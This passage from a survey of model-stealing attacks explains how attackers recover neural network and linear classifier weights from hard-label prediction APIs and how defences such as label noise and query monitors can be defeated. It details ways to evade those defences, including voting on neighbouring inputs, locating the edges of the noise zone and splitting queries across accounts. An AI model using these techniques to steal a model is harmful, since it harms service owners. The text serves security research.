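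Ito and colleagues instead measure how closely each normal lines up with the target unit's weights, in either direction. This alignment varies more on the active side. Many units in trained networks have similar weights, which can hide the difference, so the method gives less importance to directions that many units share. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, trained on handwritten digits, the method found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 from 50 bends per unit, while walking from the same bends found 337.

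In both comparisons, the attacker already knew the earlier layers exactly and the target layer's weights up to sign. A real attacker has to work with estimates, whose errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### Is the cost really polynomial?

Carlini and colleagues validated their attack by extracting nearly a million parameters from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The network had 832 hidden units in four layers. But the experiment used more than labels, since the code calculated normals from the network's weights and read from its internal state which units had switched.

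The reported running time also excluded most of the grouping. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that comparing a million bends in pairs would take weeks without optimization. This doesn't contradict their theoretical claim, because a step that takes weeks can still run in polynomial time.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, raised a more serious objection. The attacker can recover a unit only by observing it switch, but some units are active for almost every input. They found that switches become exponentially harder to observe as the network gets deeper. A single unit that rarely switches can stop the attack, and ignoring it causes non-negligible errors.

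To see why, add a third unit, max(0, x₁ + 100), to the example and raise the threshold to 106. The new unit switches off only when x₁ falls to −100, far from the other two bends. Above that value it adds (1, 0) to every normal, so the three pieces have normals (−1, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 1). An attacker who knows only the first two units can't explain these normals.

Ito and colleagues propose a solution, cross-layer extraction, that doesn't require finding the switch. While a unit stays active, its output equals its weighted sum, so its weights combine with those of the next layer. The attacker recovers the combined effect from the points where units in the next layer switch. In the example, the attacker can replace the third unit with x₁ + 100, and the copy will be correct for every input with x₁ ≥ −100.

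Carlini and colleagues later added an experiment in which they used only labels to recover a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. This addresses the complaint about internal access but not the objection about units that rarely switch. They had built the network with perpendicular weights in each hidden layer and set the biases so that each unit was active for about half of the sampled inputs. This construction excluded units that are always active and made the signs easier to find.

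The original claim therefore seems to hold for networks whose units all switch often enough, and to fail in the worst case. It is less clear how often the worst case occurs in trained networks. Ito and colleagues tested four small trained networks in 2026, and none had a unit that was always active.

### What attackers have recovered from labels alone

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) made grouping much faster in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. Their first method tests whether the same unit caused two bends, using only the bends' four normals. If it did, the four vectors span only three dimensions, because each bend's two normals span a plane that contains the direction of the unit's weights. Their second method estimates the unit's weights from each bend separately and groups bends whose estimates are nearly parallel. It grouped 2,000 bends in about a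 minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the method of Carlini and colleagues.

They applied this to a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units, trained on handwritten digits. Using only labels, they recovered the weights of the first two layers and of 26 units in the third, all up to sign. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion.

In 2026, Ito and colleagues reported the first recovery of complete trained networks with several hidden layers from labels alone. They attacked four networks, each with 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 units. Two were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

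| Network | Bends collected | Queries | Agreement with the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Clothing, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Clothing, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The attack recovered every unit that was active for more than 1% of random inputs. The hidden layers' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1, were off by less than 0.00001. The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of random noise, so they don't directly measure how often the copies agree on real digits or clothes.

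Collecting the bends used nearly all the queries, about 265,000 per bend, because each bend requires measuring two normals, with 784 entries each, to high precision. The networks had about 14,000 parameters, so the attack used around 400,000 queries per parameter with four hidden layers and 7.5 million with six. Extracting a linear classifier takes about 47 queries per weight, even at a precision of 10⁻¹². At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, extracting a network with four hidden layers would cost about $530,000, and one with six would cost about $10.6 million.

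Accurate signs weren't enough to make the attack work from start to finish. Ito and colleagues also had to deal with three problems in recovering the weights:

- Some weights were invisible. If a first-layer unit is inactive wherever a certain second-layer unit switches, the bends reveal nothing about the weight between them. The attacker has to search for an unusual bend where both units matter, or use cross-layer extraction.
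- Bends from a later layer could pass as bends from the current one. When the units in between stay in the same state, they act as a single linear function, so the bends fit together and produce a unit that doesn't exist. The attacker can predict where else such a unit would bend the boundary and check whether a bend is there.
- Several bends could lie on the same flat piece of the boundary, as seen from a middle layer. The attacker then mistakes the normal of that piece for the weights of a unit. Comparing the supposed weights with the normals already measured exposes the mistake.

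Each of the experiments so far has limits on either the size of the network or the information used.

| Attack | Hidden layers | What it recovered | Information besides labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues, trained network | 256, 256, 256, 64 | nearly a million parameters | internal state and weights |
| Carlini and colleagues, artificial network | 32, 32, 32 | whole network | none |
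| Chen, Tang and colleagues, smaller network | 64, 64, 64, 64 | 154 units, up to sign | none |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues, larger network | 256, 256, 256, 64 | 494 units, up to sign | gradients, to find the bends |
| Tang and colleagues | 96, 96, 96, 32 | all 320 signs | earlier layers and unsigned weights |
| Ito and colleagues | 16 in each of 4 or 6 | all units except those rarely or never active | none |

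The largest trained network with several hidden layers that an attacker has almost completely recovered from labels alone seems to have 96 hidden units, a few of which were too rarely active to recover, though Chen and colleagues' 2024 network has more parameters. Attackers with access to raw outputs have worked on much larger networks. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) applied their attack to a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters.

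Bends are easier to find from raw outputs than from labels, because the scores change slope wherever a unit switches on or off, while labels show this only at the decision boundary.

### Convolutional networks and unknown architectures

A convolutional network, a common type for images, applies the same small set of weights (a kernel) at every position in the image. Bends caused by different units can therefore all provide information about the same kernel, which helps the attacker. Chen, Tang and colleagues used this to recover the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing digits. The attack took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion label queries. It did not include the fully connected layers that follow.

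These two layers contain only about 2,600 parameters. Other papers claim wider results. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a label-only attack on complete convolutional networks. *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts linked by payments. Such networks are harder to query one input at a time because each node's label also depends on its neighbours.

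Most of the attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of units in each. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could work these out by counting the groups of bends in each layer and continuing until every bend is explained. Shen, Chen and colleagues recovered unknown architectures in practice in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), but they used raw outputs. In their attack, the attacker guesses the width of a layer and checks the guess against the weights recovered for the next layer. If the attacker guesses five units and there are only three, each weight vector in the next layer ends in two zeros.

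Labels can be enough to recover the architecture of a network's convolutional layers. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, infer the architecture from the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights. A convolutional unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its weights are zero everywhere else. The patch size gives the kernel size, and the distance between patches gives how far the kernel moves at each step. The method recovered the architecture of the convolutional layers exactly for every model tested, whether it used raw outputs or only labels.

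These attacks depend on the boundary having flat pieces and sharp bends. A network with a smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid, has a curved boundary with no bends. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply functions of the input by each other in their attention layers, so their boundaries aren't made of flat pieces either. None of the label-only attacks described here covers these networks. Even for ReLU networks, Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers and that the service calculates with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 levels for each colour, would not allow steps small enough to measure a normal this way.

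### Copying the behaviour instead

An attacker who only wants a working copy can train a network on the target's labels. In 2016, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* reported 99.16% agreement on test inputs after an average of 108,200 queries. Ito and colleagues' attack on the smaller networks used about 49,000 times as many queries. The comparison is rough because the targets and test inputs differed, but the gap is large enough that an attacker who wants only predictions has little reason to recover the weights.

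The two kinds of copy are likely to differ most on unusual inputs. A retrained copy fits the labels the attacker collected, so it can be wrong in regions those queries missed. A copy with the correct weights, biases and signs gives the right label everywhere, except for small errors near the boundary.

A copy can agree closely with the target without having the right weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. They first recovered some weight directions, then trained the rest of the network on the target's labels. When they stopped using the target's weights to find the signs, the signs became less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the target.

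Retraining is also less reliable on harder tasks than the 2016 figure suggests. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, Biswas and colleagues' combined method reached only 56.40% and 58.29% agreement. That was better than training on the labels alone, but recovering the initial weight directions as they did required access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and weights, which an attacker with only labels would not have.

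The recent paper *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* studies attacks on services that strictly limit how many queries a customer can make. The attacker first obtains the "backbone", which makes up most of the copy, without querying the target, then uses the allowed queries on the most informative inputs. The attack was effective on eight real-world data sets, even with a defence against model stealing in place.

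## Defences that disturb the search for the boundary

The witness-finding attack needs correct answers about inputs very close to the boundary. Once the attacker knows that the label changes at a distance between L and 2L, the first midpoint is at most L/2 from the boundary and the ninth is at most L/512 away. The model's owner can make answers in this region unreliable, or watch for customers who repeatedly query it.

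Leaving out confidence scores stops an attacker from solving equations for the weights, but it doesn't stop the witness-finding attack, which uses only labels. For a model with 112 features, it raises the attacker's cost from 1 cent to 16 cents at Amazon's 2016 price. Honest customers may lose more than that, because a bank that sees only "flagged" or "not flagged" can't check the riskiest payments first or choose its own cutoff.

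Adding noise during training doesn't help either. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) tested this by adding random noise to the training data, and found that it neither stopped model stealing nor had a significant effect on the decision boundaries. The finished classifier still has fixed weights, and the attack measures those, however the owner arrived at them. To disturb a line search, the noise has to be in the answers. (Sorting numbers into bins before scoring them also blocks line searches, but services do this for other reasons.)

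### Flipping every label with the same probability

A service can flip each label with probability ρ, whatever the input. One wrong answer can then make a bisection miss the boundary. In the three-feature example, the label changes when feature 2 is 0.5, and the attacker searches for that value between 0 and 3. The first query, at 1.5, should return a negative label. If the service flips it, the attacker keeps the half from 1.5 to 3, which doesn't contain the boundary. If the later answers are correct, they are all negative, so the search closes in on 1.5.

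The attacker then steps one unit away from the wrong place, which makes the gap 2 instead of 1. The line searches give the other two features weights of 1 and 0.25 instead of 2 and 0.5. With ρ = 0.1, the chance that all 32 answers in this example are correct is 3%.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that Lowd and Meek's algorithm can only operate without noise. That is true of the algorithm as written, but the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If each correct answer counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the average answer is 1 − 2ρ, so after k repeats the correct label leads by about k(1 − 2ρ). This lead exceeds the chance variation, which is about √k, once k exceeds 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

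Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a number of repeats that is always enough. To keep the chance of a wrong majority below η, the attacker needs at most

k = 2 ln(1/η)/(1 − 2ρ)²

repeats, rounded up to an odd number. The table uses η = one in a million and the attack on 1,000 features, which takes about 14,000 queries and $1.40 without noise. The chance that any of the 14,000 majorities is wrong is then at most 1.4%.

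| Share of wrong answers, ρ | 1/(1 − 2ρ)² | Repeats per query | Cost of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.2 | 35 | $49 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 45 | $63 |
| 25% | 4 | 111 | $155 |
| 40% | 25 | 691 | $967 |
| 45% | 100 | 2,765 | $3,871 |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a query-synthesis attack takes q queries without noise, majority voting lets it succeed against noisy answers with a number of queries that grows as q·ln(q)/(1 − 2ρ)², provided that every input gets the correct label more than half the time.

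They also measured the cost of noise, using attacks other than Lowd and Meek's. Copying the handwritten-digits classifier to a geometric error of 10⁻⁴ took 900 queries, or $0.09, without a defence, and 36,546 queries, or $3.65, when the service flipped 40% of labels. On a data set with 13 features, the same amount of noise raised the cost to only $0.51. The two results for the digits classifier come from different algorithms, so the 40-fold increase isn't due to noise alone.

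The algorithm they used against noise, by Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, is much cheaper than plain voting. Voting would need up to about 570 repeats of each of the 900 queries, or $51 in total, for a 99% chance that every majority answer is right. The algorithm needs to know ρ in advance, but an attacker can estimate ρ by repeating a single query many times.

No label-only attack could succeed with far fewer queries. A label that is wrong with probability ρ carries at most 1 − H(ρ) bits, where H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.4 this is 0.029 bits. Describing the digits classifier at this precision takes about 840 bits, so the attacker needs at least about 29,000 queries, not far below the 36,546 measured. When ρ is close to one half, 1 − H(ρ) is proportional to (1 − 2ρ)², so the minimum number of queries for any label-only attack grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², the same rate as for majority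 voting.

But the noise also gives honest customers wrong answers. At ρ = 0.4, a spam filter delivers 40% of the spam it has recognized and blocks 40% of the email it considers legitimate. Customers could repeat their queries and take the majority answer, but they would have to pay for as many repeats per answer as the attacker. Raising ρ above 0.5 doesn't protect the owner any further, because anyone can reverse the answers.

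### Giving the same wrong answer every time

A service can ensure that repeating a query reveals nothing new by always giving the same input the same label, right or wrong. To do this, it can store its answers or use a secret key to compute from each input whether to flip the label.

An attacker with continuous features can still take a vote by submitting neighbouring inputs instead of copies. In place of (1.5, 1.5, 1), the attacker sends (1.5001, 1.5, 1), (1.5, 1.5001, 1) and so on. Each is a new input with its own chance of a flipped answer, but all have the same true label unless the boundary runs between them. The spread of the neighbours limits the precision of the search, but the attacker can make that spread as small as the service's number format allows.

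The owner can respond by rounding inputs before deciding whether to flip the answer, so that all payments between €299.50 and €300.50 share one decision. The attacker then has to choose neighbours that are further apart, which loses precision, but can offset this with longer steps if the features have enough range.

Fixed flips work better when features are Boolean, because the nearest neighbour of an email differs from it by a whole word. But the filter should compute the flip from its own features. If it uses the raw text, a spammer can get a fresh answer by adding a nonsense word that the filter ignores.

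Fixed flips make errors permanent for honest customers. If a shop's €300 payment is wrongly flagged, it will be flagged again on every retry, whereas with fresh noise a second attempt would probably succeed.

### Noise only near the boundary

Most honest queries are some distance from the boundary, so an owner can leave their answers unchanged by adding noise only near the boundary, where a line search ends. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposed a layer that does this for any classifier with two labels. For each query, the layer moves every feature up and down by Δ, one feature at a time. If any move changes the label, the query is in the sensitive zone and the layer may flip the answer.

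In the bank's classifier, with weights 2 and −3 and a threshold of 4, the boundary for a two-year-old account is at €500. With Δ = 1/8, an input is in the zone if its gap is less than 3/8, because changing the heavier feature by 1/8 moves the score by 3/8. For a two-year-old account, the bank would therefore add noise to its answers for payments between about €481 and €519 and answer all others exactly.

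Inside the zone, the probability of a flip depends on a parameter b, the privacy budget (usually written ε):

ρ = 1/2 − √(e²ᵇ − 1)/(2 + 2eᵇ)

The formula limits what two noisy answers reveal about whether their true labels match, by keeping the odds of a match between e⁻ᵇ and eᵇ. Zheng and colleagues call this guarantee boundary differential privacy. With b = 1, the service flips 16% of answers. If two answers match, the odds that their true labels also match are then (0.84² + 0.16²)/(2 × 0.84 × 0.16) ≈ 2.7 to 1, which is the upper limit of e to 1. With b = 0.01, the service flips 46% of answers and the odds are almost even.

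They tested the layer on logistic regression models and small neural networks trained on two data sets with about 110 features each, scaled from −1 to 1. With Δ = 1/8 and b = 0.01, the copies' agreement with the target on inputs in the zone fell by up to 12 percentage points. The size of the zone affected agreement more than the amount of noise did. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced agreement by up to 12 points, while lowering b from 0.64 to 0.01 reduced it by at most 4.

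In most of the tests, the layer left more than 80% of answers unchanged after 20,000 queries. Since it flips 46% of answers in the zone, a share of 80% means that about 43% of the queries fell in the zone. Customers whose inputs are mostly far from the boundary would have fewer answers flipped. Answers to borderline cases become little better than chance, and these may be the cases where customers most need a model.

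The privacy guarantee covers two answers, but an attacker can collect thousands. Zheng and colleagues therefore store each noisy answer and return it if the same input is sent again. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) attacked the layer with such repeats. The attacker sends each query twice, estimates how uncertain the average answer is, and keeps doubling the number of repeats until the uncertainty is small enough. On four data sets with 5 to 112 features, the copied models agreed with the target on more than 80% of test inputs, close to the result without a defence.

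This is weaker evidence against the layer than it seems. Yan and colleagues don't mention the layer's stored answers, which would make all the repeats identical. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) describes the layer as failing against a later attack when it doesn't store answers. Yan and colleagues also set b to 1, which flips 16% of the answers. Overcoming the 46% flip rate that Zheng and colleagues used would take about 90 times as many repeats in a majority vote.

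However, storing answers stops only exact repeats, and an attacker with continuous features can again use neighbouring inputs instead. With a linear classifier, inputs on the negative side always get a negative label outside the zone, but almost half of them get a positive one inside it. The attacker can therefore submit 25 inputs very close together and check whether any comes back positive. If they are inside the zone, the chance that none comes back positive is about one in six million. A majority vote would need about 6,200 answers to be as reliable.

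The attacker can use this test to bisect for one edge of the zone instead of the boundary. More noise inside the zone makes its edges easier to find. Each edge is a hyperplane parallel to the boundary, so line searches to one edge give the same ratios between weights. A search from the positive side finds the other edge, and the threshold is halfway between them. In the bank example, the edges are at about €481 and €519 and the midpoint is €500.

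If a linear classifier has continuous features, an attacker seems able to locate the boundary within the zone, although Zheng and colleagues claim that no number of queries is enough. Their tests don't rule this out, because their simulated attacker trained a copy on the noisy labels without averaging the labels of neighbouring points or looking for the zone's edges.

### Answering with a different classifier each time

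A zone has no edges to find if the noise fades out gradually. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014), in *Adding robustness to support vector machines against adversarial reverse engineering*, achieve this by training a distribution of linear classifiers instead of one. They choose the mean and covariance of a multivariate Gaussian so that any classifier drawn from it predicts accurately. The service draws a new classifier for every query. The classifiers agree on most inputs but disagree near the average boundary.

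Suppose the average weights are (4, −2), the threshold is zero, and each weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how often randomly drawn weights give a different label from the average weights.

| Input | Average score | Chance of a different label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.2% |
| (1, 1.9) | 0.2 | 43% |
| (1, 1.99) | 0.02 | 49.3% |

Majority voting takes a very large number of queries because the noise gets worse as the search nears the boundary. The input (1, 1.99) needs about 100 times as many repeats as (1, 1.9), so each additional decimal digit of precision multiplies the number of queries by about 100. If the flip probability were the same everywhere, an additional digit would take only three or four more halvings, each with the same number of repeats.

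Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this defence on 15 data sets against attackers who use active learning. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the error in the recovered weights was typically about ten times larger than with a single classifier, with or without independent noise, and the service's accuracy did not drop notably.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried their own attacks on this defence, and the query-synthesis attacks failed. For each input queried in an attack, they drew 1,000 classifiers and measured how often the label differed from the original classifier's. The average rate was close to one half, sometimes slightly above it, because the inputs were very near the boundary. Where the probability of a different label exceeds one half, majority voting gives the wrong label, and the attacker can't tell in advance where that happens.

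Ordinary passive learning succeeded, because it doesn't concentrate on the boundary. The attacker submits random inputs of length 1, adds up those with a positive label, and subtracts those with a negative one. The parts of the inputs at right angles to the weight vector tend to cancel, while the parts along it accumulate. For example, the classifier with weights (4, −2) returns these labels:

| Input | Label | Contribution to the sum |
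| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | positive | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | negative | (0, −1) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | negative | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | positive | (0.8, 0.6) |

The contributions add up to (2.4, −1.2), which points in exactly the same direction as (4, −2). Four inputs would rarely work this well, but the estimate improves as the attacker adds more. An occasional changed label affects only its own term in the sum, whereas in a bisection it would send the rest of the attack in the wrong direction.

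Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed up to 10,000 queries for a geometric error of about 0.1, and about 10 million for an error of 0.001. At $0.0001 per query, a rough copy costs at most $1 and a fairly precise one about $1,000. They conclude that the defence is not secure against passive learning. It does protect much better against someone who wants accurate weights than against someone who wants a rough copy. Without the defence, 900 queries had been enough for an error ten times smaller on the digits.

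Honest customers get nearly the same accuracy but less consistent answers. The bank might flag a borderline payment on Monday and let an identical one through on Tuesday. Storing the answers would fix this for identical payments, but not for nearly identical ones. A lender that has to explain its decisions may also find this harder, because no single set of weights produced them.

### Detecting line searches

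A service can look for the attack in its query logs instead of changing its answers. Lowd and Meek's line searches leave an obvious trace. With 1,000 features, the attack sends about 12,000 inputs that each differ from the same starting input in only one feature. Most of them also lie close to the boundary. In a final bisection of nine queries, the last six are at most a sixteenth as far from the boundary as the starting input.

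Quiring and colleagues borrowed a monitor from digital watermarking that counts how many queries fall within a margin around the boundary. PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, checks whether the distribution of a customer's queries differs from that of benign queries. Kesarwani and colleagues (2018) estimate how much of the model a customer has learned by fitting a decision tree to the queries and the model's answers. Yan and colleagues instead measure how strongly the queries and answers correlate with the training data, and subtract what earlier queries have already revealed.

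In 2020, Yan and colleagues compared their monitor with one by Kesarwani and colleagues on a spam filter with 46 features. The attacker solved equations and repeated each of 47 queries to average out noise. The filter's owner wanted an alarm when the attacker's copy agreed with the filter on 60% of test emails.

| Repeats | Total queries | Actual agreement | Estimate by Yan and colleagues' monitor | Estimate by the decision-tree monitor |
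| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 799 | 69.9% | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| 36 | 1,692 | 89.9% | 82.4% | 60.0% |

Both monitors raised the alarm late, and the decision-tree monitor did so only when the copy was already good. But the attacks tested weren't line searches, so the figures are weak evidence of how soon either monitor would detect a witness-finding attack. Yan and colleagues left PRADA out of the comparison because an equation-solving attack can finish before PRADA has enough queries to form a distribution. A witness-finding attack would give PRADA many more queries.

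Yan and colleagues don't report how often their monitor flags honest customers, which matters a lot when attackers are rare. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and a monitor catches every attacker but flags 1% of honest customers. It then raises about 100 false alarms for each attacker it catches. Some honest behaviour looks like a line search. A loan applicant may try several incomes to see which is high enough, and a shop may retry a declined payment with a smaller amount. Yan and colleagues cite Juuti and colleagues' finding that the watermark-based approach raises many false alarms and doesn't suit inputs with many features.

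An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts. The line searches are independent, so 1,000 accounts could measure one weight each with about 14 queries, which is no more than a curious applicant might send. To catch this, the service has to analyse all its customers' queries together. Zheng and colleagues argue that this would lead to many false alarms and eventually make the service shut down early, but they didn't measure this. Yan and colleagues say that their monitor could help against colluding accounts, but they leave that problem mainly to the design of the service.

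Mixing in ordinary queries hides the attack from monitors that check only the overall distribution of queries. Adding nine ordinary queries for each attack query raises the total from 14,000 to 140,000, which costs $14. A monitor that searches for pairs of inputs differing in one feature would still detect the attack, because those pairs remain in the log. But the attacker can avoid such pairs by searching along directions that change every feature at once, then solving for the weights from the boundary points. This takes about the same number of queries.

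The clustering of queries near the boundary is harder to hide. An answer the attacker can already predict reveals nothing, so a precise attack has to keep querying inputs close to the boundary. An attacker who doesn't need much precision can avoid this by training a copy of the classifier on the answers to ordinary-looking queries. With 1,000 features, training a copy that gets 1% of labels wrong takes very roughly 100,000 queries, or $10.

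As Oliynyk and colleagues point out, detection can't protect a model on its own. The owner only learns that someone is stealing the model or has already done so, and still has to act, for example by closing the account. An early alarm does more damage to the witness-finding attack, which measures one weight at a time, than to retraining.

Yan and colleagues use their monitor to control the noise, making a customer's answers less reliable as the estimate of what the customer has learned rises. In their tests, this kept the copies' agreement with the target between 50% and 60%. For a classifier with two labels, 50% can be no better than guessing. After 20,000 queries, the protected models' accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings. The monitor also counts honest queries, so an honest customer who sends many may get worse answers than a new customer.
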